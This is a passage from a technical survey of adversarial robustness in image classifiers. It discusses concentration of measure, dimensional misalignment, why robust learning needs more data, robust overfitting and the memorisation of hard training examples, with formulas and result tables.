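With an error rate of 1%, the distance to the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. So occasional errors at a distance of 5.5 imply an error about 24 times closer. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so only a small part of it points towards the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

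Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images, this distance was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

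The flat model can also miss nearby errors. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

If a network misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of all the copies are mathematically guaranteed to lie within σz(μ) of an error, even if the boundary is not flat. The guarantee does not cover the original image, for which the evidence is experimental.

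If errors on noisy images and errors under attack are linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy images, and that training on noisy images gave some protection against attacks. The exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small attacks but was no more accurate on noisy images.

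Errors on noisy images are also hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

### Measuring concentration in real images

Natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the sphere bound does not apply to them directly. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended the argument to images with colour values between 0 and 1, which form a cube with one dimension per value. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state the result as a lower bound on the probability that a random image from a class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example:

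$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

U is the class's highest density in the cube. The bound applies only if the network assigns less than half of the cube to that class, but it holds even for networks that make no errors on unaltered images.

If a class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and more than 99% of its images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an adversarial example. For comparison, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it 1.74. But if the images of a class used only half the range of each colour value, they would occupy 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube.

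Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are this localised by shrinking high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes. As resolution increased, each class's share of the space fell exponentially, contrary to what the theorem requires, yet adversarial examples became easier to construct. The theorem therefore does not explain the trend, and they leave open whether it comes from how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or from the design of neural networks.

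Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also measured concentration more directly in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for a region that contains at least a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach. If real images were as concentrated as points on the 500-dimensional sphere, every region with that share of the images would have most images nearby.

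They drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, one such region contained 5.94% of test images, and 18.13% were inside it or within 8/255 of it. Among regions about as large as the clean error of Mądry and colleagues' network, the best they found would give a robust error of 29.21%, compared with 52.96% for the network itself. On MNIST the two figures were much closer, at 8.28% and 10.70%.

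*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found much better regions by dividing the space with a single flat boundary. The method looks for a direction in which images vary widely compared with how far an attacker can push them, and treats the images at one extreme as errors. On CIFAR-10, a region with 5.22% of test images grew to only 6.28% after adding the images an attacker could push into it with a budget of 8/255. On artificial normal data, where the smallest possible size after this growth is 84.13%, the method gave 84.18%.

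A classifier that made errors only in this CIFAR-10 region would have a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, compared with 73.71% for the leading network, so the concentration of the images cannot account for most of today's robust error. This does not show that anyone can train such a classifier, because the researchers built the region without using the labels, and it may contain images that are easy for a network to classify.

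In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans illustrate this with two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class. The error region that is hardest to reach lies at the outer edge of one class, far from the other, where a trained network is least likely to err. They therefore considered only regions whose images have uncertain labels on average, measured by how much people disagreed about them. For CIFAR-10 networks with at least 8% clean error, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. The current leader is still about eight points below the 82% limit, and its clean error is below 8%, which could only raise the limit.

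Part of the remaining gap could come from limits on computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes artificial problems where a robust classifier exists and could be identified from enough data, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. These algorithms learn only from estimated averages over the data.

### The dimensional misalignment hypothesis

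The measurements above concern how photographs are arranged. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class, most of which are not photographs. They propose that these sets extend in far too many dimensions, so almost any image lies close to the set for every class.

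They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class such as "cat" as all inputs to which the network gives that label with more than 90% probability. To sample it, they start from random noise and change the image step by step to raise the probability of "cat", stopping once it passes 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions with the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

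Each λ measures how much the samples vary in one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the undefended RobustBench network with 94.78% clean accuracy, and about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were over 130,000 (out of 150,528) and about 20.

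Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. Samples from most classes looked like noise to people, but a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse (ratio 140), dog (133) and deer (80).

Salvatore and colleagues also modelled a class as an ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. As its number of dimensions rose from very few to all 3,072, its typical distance from a random point fell from about 22 to about 7. The model illustrates the mechanism, but 7 is still four times the largest ℓ2 change possible at 8/255. In the real networks, the distance fell much further, towards zero for the sets with the most dimensions.

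Training can change which inputs a network classifies as a cat, which is what the hypothesis concerns. The concentration argument instead depends on the number of dimensions, but the number of colour values in an image is fixed and the photographs already vary in few dimensions.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The sampling starts from noise that already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples stay close to that noise and keep almost all of its dimensions, so a high ratio may partly reflect how easily the network is fooled. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, because they typically give only 60% to 70% probability to images they classify correctly. Finally, the comparison with people relies on photographs, but a person would also recognise a drawing of a cat or a very noisy picture of one, so the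 human concept may have more dimensions than the photographs do.

None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the number of dimensions, so the correlation does not show whether reducing it would make a network more robust.

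## Why robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning

In the two-sphere task, the ellipsoid network made no test errors after training on one million points, but it needed more data to be safe from an attacker. A training set can therefore be large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how much more data robustness can require.

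They started from a puzzling result on CIFAR-10. One of their adversarially trained networks classified nearly all of its attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%.

### Two overlapping clouds of points

To study the problem exactly, Schmidt and colleagues used artificial data with d coordinates and two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One class is centred on an unknown vector θ* and the other on −θ*. Each point is the centre of its class plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ:

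$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector θ* has length √d, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate is on the order of d^(1/4), which is 7.4 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A single coordinate is therefore nearly useless for telling the classes apart, so a classifier has to combine many of them.

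A simple learner multiplies each training point by its label and averages the results to get a weight vector w. It then classifies a new point x by the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ.

### Why one example can be enough without an attacker

With a single training example, w is θ* plus some noise g. A new point from the positive class is θ* plus fresh noise h, and its score has four parts:

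$$\langle w, x\rangle = \langle\theta^{*},\theta^{*}\rangle + \langle\theta^{*},h\rangle + \langle g,\theta^{*}\rangle + \langle g,h\rangle$$

The first part is exactly d. The two middle parts are random, with a typical size of σ√d, and the last has a typical size of σ²√d. If σ = c·d^(1/4), the last part has a typical size of c²d, and the middle parts grow more slowly than d. When c is small enough, the first part outweighs the others and the score is positive, as it should be.

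If d = 3,072, σ = 4 and every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1, the first part of the score is 3,072 and the random parts together have a standard deviation of about 940. These numbers and those in the next table are an illustration and do not come from Schmidt and colleagues. The score has the wrong sign for about 0.05% of new points, so one training example gives about 99.95% clean accuracy, even though the noise in every coordinate is four times the signal.

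### What the attacker changes

An attacker with budget ε can move each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the score. This reduces the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If w were equal to θ*, the sum would be 3,072, and an attacker with ε = 0.5 would remove 1,536, half of the average score. But learning w from one example adds noise, which raises the average size of its coordinates from 1 to 3.3. The attacker can then remove about 5,050, which is more than the average score. On a random new point, the errors in w mostly cancel out, but the attacker prevents this by choosing the direction of the change separately for each coordinate.

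Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each coordinate of w to σ/√n, which leaves the attacker less to exploit:

| Training examples | Average size of a coordinate of w | Amount the attacker can remove | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 5,055 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 2,751 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.31 | 2,011 | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1,536 | practically 0 |

The same reasoning gives the general rule. When noise dominates w, the sum of its absolute values is about 0.8·d·σ/√n. The attacker removes less than the average score of d only if 0.8·εσ/√n is below 1, so n must exceed about 0.64·ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √d, the number of examples must grow like

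$$n \sim \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) give a similar sketch of the argument in *Kernels, Data & Physics* and trace the need for extra examples to the same term, the product of the attacker's change and the noise in w.

### Why a better algorithm cannot avoid this

The calculation above concerns one simple learner. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learner can do much better, whatever its design or computing power. They assumed that θ* itself is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and argued as follows:

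1. After n examples, everything the learner can know about θ* is a normal distribution around an estimate μ′, which is the average example shrunk towards zero.
2. Given this knowledge, new positive points are centred on μ′ and new negative points on −μ′, with the same spread.
3. If every coordinate of μ′ is at most ε in size, the attacker can subtract μ′ from each positive point and add it to each negative one. Both clouds are then centred on zero and look identical.
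4. No classifier can tell identical clouds apart, so it gets half of the points wrong on average.

With few examples, μ′ is small and the attack in step 3 is within the budget. In numbers, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, nearly one half, whenever

$$n \le \frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}$$

With σ² of order √d, this matches what the averaging learner needs, up to constants and a factor of log d. With this few examples, a trained classifier is barely more robust than one that always gives the same answer, which also has a robust error of one half. The attack makes the same change to every point in a class, and it works against every classifier trained on the same examples. Similarly, adversarial examples for one real network often transfer to others.

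Later work sharpened the result. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the exact lowest loss achievable with a given number of examples and accounts for noise that the original bound ignores. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) does not assume that θ* is drawn at random, and it gives matching upper and lower bounds.

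### What the square root means for real images

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the square root of the dimension is about 55. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values, it is 388, so 49 times as many dimensions require seven times as many examples. These figures omit constants, so they show only how the requirement grows, and the constants in the proofs are too loose to give the actual number of examples needed. At ε = 1/4 and 3,072 dimensions, the proofs guarantee that 222 examples are enough but do not rule out that a single example would be enough.

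The budget also has a different scale from the one for images because it is relative to class centres with coordinates of about 1, so 8/255 cannot be used directly. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example is enough for robust accuracy too when ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.034 in 3,072 dimensions. The gap in the number of examples needed can therefore vanish at very small budgets.

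They name two more ways around the bound. Real images may have less noise relative to the signal than the model assumes. Designers may also build in prior knowledge that helps an algorithm do well on the kinds of θ* that occur in practice, even if it does badly on others, as they already do in part with convolutional networks.

In the two-Gaussian model, removing the last errors takes few extra examples. Six more cut the robust error in the table from 26% to 0.2%, because all points are of one kind and each new example improves the same average. The model can explain why 50,000 images give high clean accuracy and much lower robust accuracy, but not why a few errors persist after training has removed the rest. Unlike the model, real datasets contain many rare kinds of image, and examples of one kind may do little to reduce errors on another.

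### The Bernoulli model

Schmidt and colleagues built a second model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns. Each coordinate of a new point matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is on the order of d^(−1/4). In 3,072 dimensions with a match rate of 67%, one example is almost certainly enough to give a clean error of at most 1%.

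Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. When ε is comparable to τ, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. When ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it is trained on.

A nonlinear rounding step before classification removes the problem. It replaces every coordinate that is zero or higher with +1 and every negative one with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 can lower a +1 to 0.2, for example, but the rounding turns it back into +1. This undoes the whole attack, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. The two models differ greatly in difficulty, but only when there is an attacker.

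### Experiments with smaller training sets

MNIST digits are almost black and white, so they resemble the Bernoulli model, whereas CIFAR-10 photographs use the full range of colour values. To test whether the theory predicts how networks behave, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. They attacked every network with 20 steps of PGD. For each training-set size, they reported the best result across several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes.

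On all three datasets, networks needed significantly more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on the large SVHN set, where clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did. Because PGD can miss errors, the real difference may be larger.

The researchers then replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with fixed filters that removed small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels. The network needed far fewer images to become robust. Against a budget of 0.1, adding the filters without changing the training method gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. On CIFAR-10, similar filters made no significant difference. The original MNIST network could have learned such filters, so the gain came from knowledge about the data that the researchers had built in.

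### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, found that most theory in this area rests on simple artificial distributions like these. How much they reveal about photographs depends on which features of the distributions matter.

One such feature is the distance between the classes. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a straight boundary can separate. If the distance between them is close to the attacker's budget, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to the dimension of the data. If the budget is much smaller than the distance, the gap between robust and ordinary learning disappears.

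Schmidt and colleagues left open how many examples robust learning needs in the standard theory of learning, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. This theory concerns how many examples are enough to learn a given class of rules, whatever the distribution of the data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

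This is compatible with the two-Gaussian result. PAC sample complexity is the number of examples needed for the hardest distribution, which is on the order of d for linear rules. Two Gaussian clouds are an unusually easy case, requiring one example for ordinary accuracy and about √d for robust accuracy, both below d. An attacker can therefore increase the number of examples needed for an easy distribution without increasing the number needed for the hardest one.

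The PAC guarantee also covers only the best possible learner. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) recounts a proof by Montasser and colleagues that, for some classes of rules, every learner that must pick a single rule from the class can fail, while a learner that may go outside the class succeeds. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) uses bagging, which trains many rules on random resamples of the data and combines their votes. Adversarial training instead picks one network by minimising the worst-case training loss. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that kind of learning can need an arbitrarily large, or even infinite, number of examples.

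The same work describes classes of rules for which the last few perturbations account for the extra examples needed. A learner that may ignore a small share of the permitted changes to each input needs only about as many examples as in ordinary learning, but having to resist slightly more of those changes can raise the number to that of full adversarial learning.

### When more data lowers clean performance

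Extra examples can also make an adversarially trained classifier worse on unattacked inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi studied this in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), using a version of the two-Gaussian model. The classifier's loss is the negative of its score for the correct class, and each weight has a fixed maximum size.

In this setting, adversarial training averages each coordinate over the labelled examples and gives the coordinate full weight if that average is larger than ε in size. Otherwise, it gives the coordinate no weight, because the attacker could more than cancel its contribution. The table applies this rule to a single coordinate with a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the values in Min and colleagues' simulation, and shows the expected clean score as a percentage of the best possible one.

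| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ε = 0.9 | Adversarial training, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| 4 | 68% | 51% | 41% |
| 16 | 95% | 58% | 34% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 16% |
| 400 | 100% | 84% | 2% |

With ε = 0.9, more data always helps, but ordinary training improves faster than robust training at first. The gap between them widens from 3 points to 37 and then shrinks. Chen and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general for budgets below the signal. With ε = 1.2, more data soon hurts. A small sample sometimes has an average above 1.2 by luck, and the classifier then uses the coordinate. A large sample reliably shows that the signal is below the budget, so training drops the coordinate.

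Min and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which the clean loss falls, rises and falls again when the budget is just below the signal. But under the objective they define, the clean loss falls steadily for every budget below the signal. Chen and colleagues give limits for the same model that correspond to a classifier giving weak coordinates full weight with the wrong sign, although zero weight would be better under the objective.

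A second model shows the harm without any averaging. Each pair of points has one from each class, one a small distance μ above a horizontal line and the other μ below it. Before training, the line is the boundary and every point is on the correct side. Training on an upper point pushes the boundary down until it is ε below that point. If ε is larger than 2μ, the boundary ends up below the lower point of the pair, and the classifier gets that point wrong.

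In both models, an attacker needs a large budget to cause lasting harm. In the Gaussian model, the budget must be enough to move a typical point past the midpoint between the two class centres, and in the second model, it must be enough to move the point all the way to the other class. For images, ε is usually chosen to rule out such budgets. But a photograph has many features of different strengths, and some may be weaker than the budget even if the object stays recognisable. In a Gaussian model with several coordinates, training eventually drops the weak ones and keeps the rest. Any clean errors that only those weak features could have prevented then remain, however much data is added, and they also count as robust errors.

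### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Min and colleagues measured performance without an attacker. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) showed in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, with few examples, adversarial training can also do worse than ordinary training under the attack it trains against.

Their model has one useful coordinate, equal to +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and d − 1 coordinates of pure noise. The attacker may change only the useful coordinate, by less than r/2, so the correct label never changes. They call this a directed attack because the whole perturbation targets the information that identifies the class. The training set has fewer examples than the model has noise coordinates, so a classifier can separate the training set perfectly using the noise alone.

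Training finds the linear boundary that is as far as possible from all training points. Adversarial training first moves each point towards the other class by up to ε, which shrinks the useful difference between the classes from r to r − 2ε. The differences due to noise stay the same size, so the classifier relies on them more.

With 1,000 dimensions, 50 examples, r = 12, noise of standard deviation 1 and a perturbation budget of 4, the formula gives a robust error of about 0.4% after ordinary training and about 19% after adversarial training. Adversarial training makes the predictions somewhat more stable, but it adds more clean errors than it removes unstable predictions.

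Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers. They pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds and let the attacker brighten or darken only the bird. Adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attack was motion blur, adversarial training hurt at 20 images and helped at 50. It also hurt on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out any 2-by-2 block of pixels. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, and a more exact search for the worst mask during training made the results worse. They also observed the harm where ordinary training already had a clean error below 10%, so it was not limited to classifiers that had learned almost nothing.

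These experiments do not cover the usual small ℓ∞ changes, which are spread over the whole image. Adversarial training also clearly helps on full CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. But a rare kind of image may have only a few dozen examples, and nobody has shown whether similar harm occurs within such a group. In the linear model, the classifier separates its training points by noise particular to each one. This noise does not help it classify new points, even if every training prediction is correct and stable.

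## How hard examples are memorised

In Clarysse and colleagues' linear model, adversarial training with few examples separates the training points using noise particular to each one. Image classifiers trained on full datasets fail in a similar way late in training. They learn to resist attacks on the last difficult training images but become easier to attack on new ones.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks against PGD on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test error tends to fall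 until the end.

The same thing happened on other datasets:

| Dataset and budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Clean test error, best point to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% to 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% to 50.5% |

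The ImageNet row is less reliable, because its final robust error fluctuated by about nine points from epoch to epoch.

During robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so the whole increase was in boundary error, which went from 29.3% to 38.0%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed the test images that lost their robustness in this phase and found that networks still classified them correctly without an attack. Robust overfitting therefore mainly makes correct predictions vulnerable to attack. It does not raise clean error, which is the upper limit on robust inaccuracy.

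The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from the epoch where the network did best on images held out of training. Much of the apparent progress in training methods came from stopping at the right time. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The TRADES figure also came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

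Cutting the learning rate more gradually slowed the rise in error but did not prevent it. Wider networks were more robust both at their best point and at the end of training, but they still lost robustness between the two. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls the gap between robust training error and robust test error a persistent challenge.

### Why memorising rare examples helps ordinary training

Ordinary networks also fit nearly all their training images, including odd and mislabelled ones, usually with little harm to test accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why this can be necessary. He treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of image. A bird class, for example, might include different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail.

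In a training set of n images, some kinds of image appear only once. If such a kind has a frequency of around 1/n, similar images will probably appear when the model is used, and memorising the label will help to classify them. But the image may also be an outlier that will never recur. A learner cannot distinguish the two cases from one example, so it does best to memorise the label in both.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training images drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training images are then the only one of their kind in the training set. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these images has an error about seven points higher.

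He also gave memorisation a precise definition. For a training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, it is the difference that including the image makes to the network's accuracy on that same image:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } x_i\big] - P\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } x_i\big]$$

If networks trained with an image label it correctly 98% of the time and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the image's memorisation score is 0.88. An ordinary picture of a ship scores near zero because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other ships in the training set.

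Some direct evidence supports this account. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) looked for pairs of training and test images in which removing the training image makes a network fail on the test image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Feldman also cites networks trained under a privacy guarantee that prevents them from memorising single labels. One reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the guarantee, although private training may lower accuracy for other reasons too.

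Memorisation can also hurt when a mislabelled image belongs to a common kind, because the other examples of that kind would have given the right answer. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how well the theoretical settings in this area represent typical datasets.

### Atypical images under attack

In Schmidt and colleagues' two-Gaussian model, one training example can give high clean accuracy but almost no robustness. If the same holds for rare images, memorising one should improve clean accuracy on others of its kind but do little for robustness.

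In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined how memorising atypical training images affects test accuracy on CIFAR-100. They called a training image atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, and about 40% of the training images were. They then measured accuracy on the test images whose correct classification depended on an atypical training image. During adversarial training, clean accuracy on these test images gradually rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10% throughout, even when the larger of two networks correctly classified practically all the atypical training images under attack.

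Memorising these atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical ones. A network trained only on typical images, with scores below 0.02, had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. When Xu and colleagues added all the atypical images, these figures fell to 85% and 44%, even though the training set was much larger. They suspect the harm comes from images that resemble another class, such as a CIFAR-100 plate that looks like an apple. A network trained to classify this picture as a plate throughout the perturbation budget will probably also classify part of the input space that belongs to apples as plates.

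The comparison can show harm from atypical training images but almost no benefit, because the typical test set excludes every image that any one of them noticeably helps a model classify in ordinary training.

### Scoring difficulty

Computing a memorisation score means training many networks with and without each image, so researchers often use scores that need only a single training run. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) add up each image's 0-1 loss over epochs, which counts the epochs in which the network misclassifies it. An image that the network gets wrong in 80 of the first 90 epochs scores 80, and the hardest examples are those with the highest scores.

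Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, instead average the loss on the attacked image over all epochs and convert it to a rank within the training set:

$$d(x) = P\big[\bar L(x) > \bar L(\tilde x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big[\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big]$$

Here x̃ is a random training image, and L̄ is the average loss. A value of 0.9 means the image is harder than about 90% of the others.

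Such rankings are quite stable. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.85, which means they put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. For a given kind of attack, difficulty therefore depends mostly on the image and its label rather than on the particular training run.

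### Why an attack makes hard examples harder

An attack moves every image towards the decision boundary, but this matters most for images that are already close to it. Lee and colleagues proved this for a simple linear classifier with two classes. For an image on the correct side at distance D from the boundary, the training gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, which is:

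$$\frac{1}{1+e^{D}}$$

An attack with budget ε reduces D to D − ε. In an illustration with invented numbers, a hard example is at distance 1, an easy one is at distance 4 and the budget is 1. The hard example's value rises from 0.27 to 0.50 and the easy one's from 0.02 to 0.05, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The theorem applies only when the budget is smaller than the average of the two distances. Beyond that, the hard example's value approaches its maximum of 1 and the gap starts to shrink.

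Real networks behaved similarly. When Lee and colleagues raised the perturbation budget used in training from zero to 8/255, the average error on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images grew substantially, while the error on the 10,000 easiest barely changed.

The timing also fits. After the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images just as it began to fall on the test set. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. Liu and colleagues saw the same sequence when they divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty. The easiest group's loss fell first, and the hardest groups' loss fell fastest during overfitting. This evidence is only suggestive, since the drop in learning rate could have caused both changes.

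### Robust, non-robust and memorisation features

To explain why fitting hard examples would hurt, Lee and colleagues describe each image using three types of feature. The table shows how strongly each type points to the correct class on average. Features that are present also carry random noise.

| Feature | Normal image | Hard image during training | Hard image not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
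| Robust | η | absent | absent |
| Non-robust (many) | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorisation | absent | η | βη |

The attacker can shift each feature by ε, which is larger than βη but smaller than η. Adversarial training therefore gives the non-robust features no weight, as with the weak coordinates in Min and colleagues' model. With m normal and n hard training images, it weights the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio m to n.

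On a new hard image, this classifier can use only the memorisation feature, which is now weak enough for the attacker to reverse. Adding hard examples to the training set therefore raises clean accuracy on new hard images but lowers robust accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues also prove that clean and robust accuracy both fall on normal images.

The proof that hard examples lower robust accuracy on normal images relies on the classifier adding a fixed offset to its score. Normal images lack the memorisation feature, so reducing the weight on the robust feature shrinks their score without changing its sign. Accuracy falls only because the offset matters more as the score shrinks. Even with the offset, the effect can be tiny. If η is 2, ε is 1 and the offset is 0.5, making a fifth of the training set hard lowers robust accuracy on normal images by about 0.2 percentage points.

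The model also assumes much of what it is meant to explain, namely a feature that is strong in training and weak afterwards, so the evidence for memorisation comes from the experiments.

### Training with and without the hardest images

Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on the 45,000 left after removing the 5,000 hardest. On those 5,000 images, the first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second had 0%. When they held out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly under attack.

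By Feldman's definition, the network had memorised the hard images. The contrast is less surprising given that these networks fail under attack on about half of all new images, since the hardest tenth of any collection would fall almost entirely within that half. Removing 5,000 hard images together may also remove similar images, some of which could have helped the network learn to classify the others.

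Training on hard images alone is a stricter test, because the network is then judged on the ordinary test set. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images:

| Training budget | Easiest 10,000: clean accuracy | Easiest 10,000: robust accuracy | Hardest 10,000: clean accuracy | Hardest 10,000: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
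| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but they were useless for adversarial training at 8/255, where training on them gave a robust accuracy below the 10% that always giving the same answer would achieve.

The hard images came disproportionately from certain classes, which alone could lower test accuracy, but Liu and colleagues also got a nearly useless network at 8/255 when they trained on the 1,000 hardest images from each class. Training for longer and changing the optimiser did not help. Their network trained on the easiest 10,000 images showed no robust overfitting, while one trained on a random 10,000 did.

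### What removal and random labels show

In practice, hard images are mixed with easier ones. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, removed 10,000 images just before the learning rate dropped, and continued training on the rest. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that chooses its starting points adaptively.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
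|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

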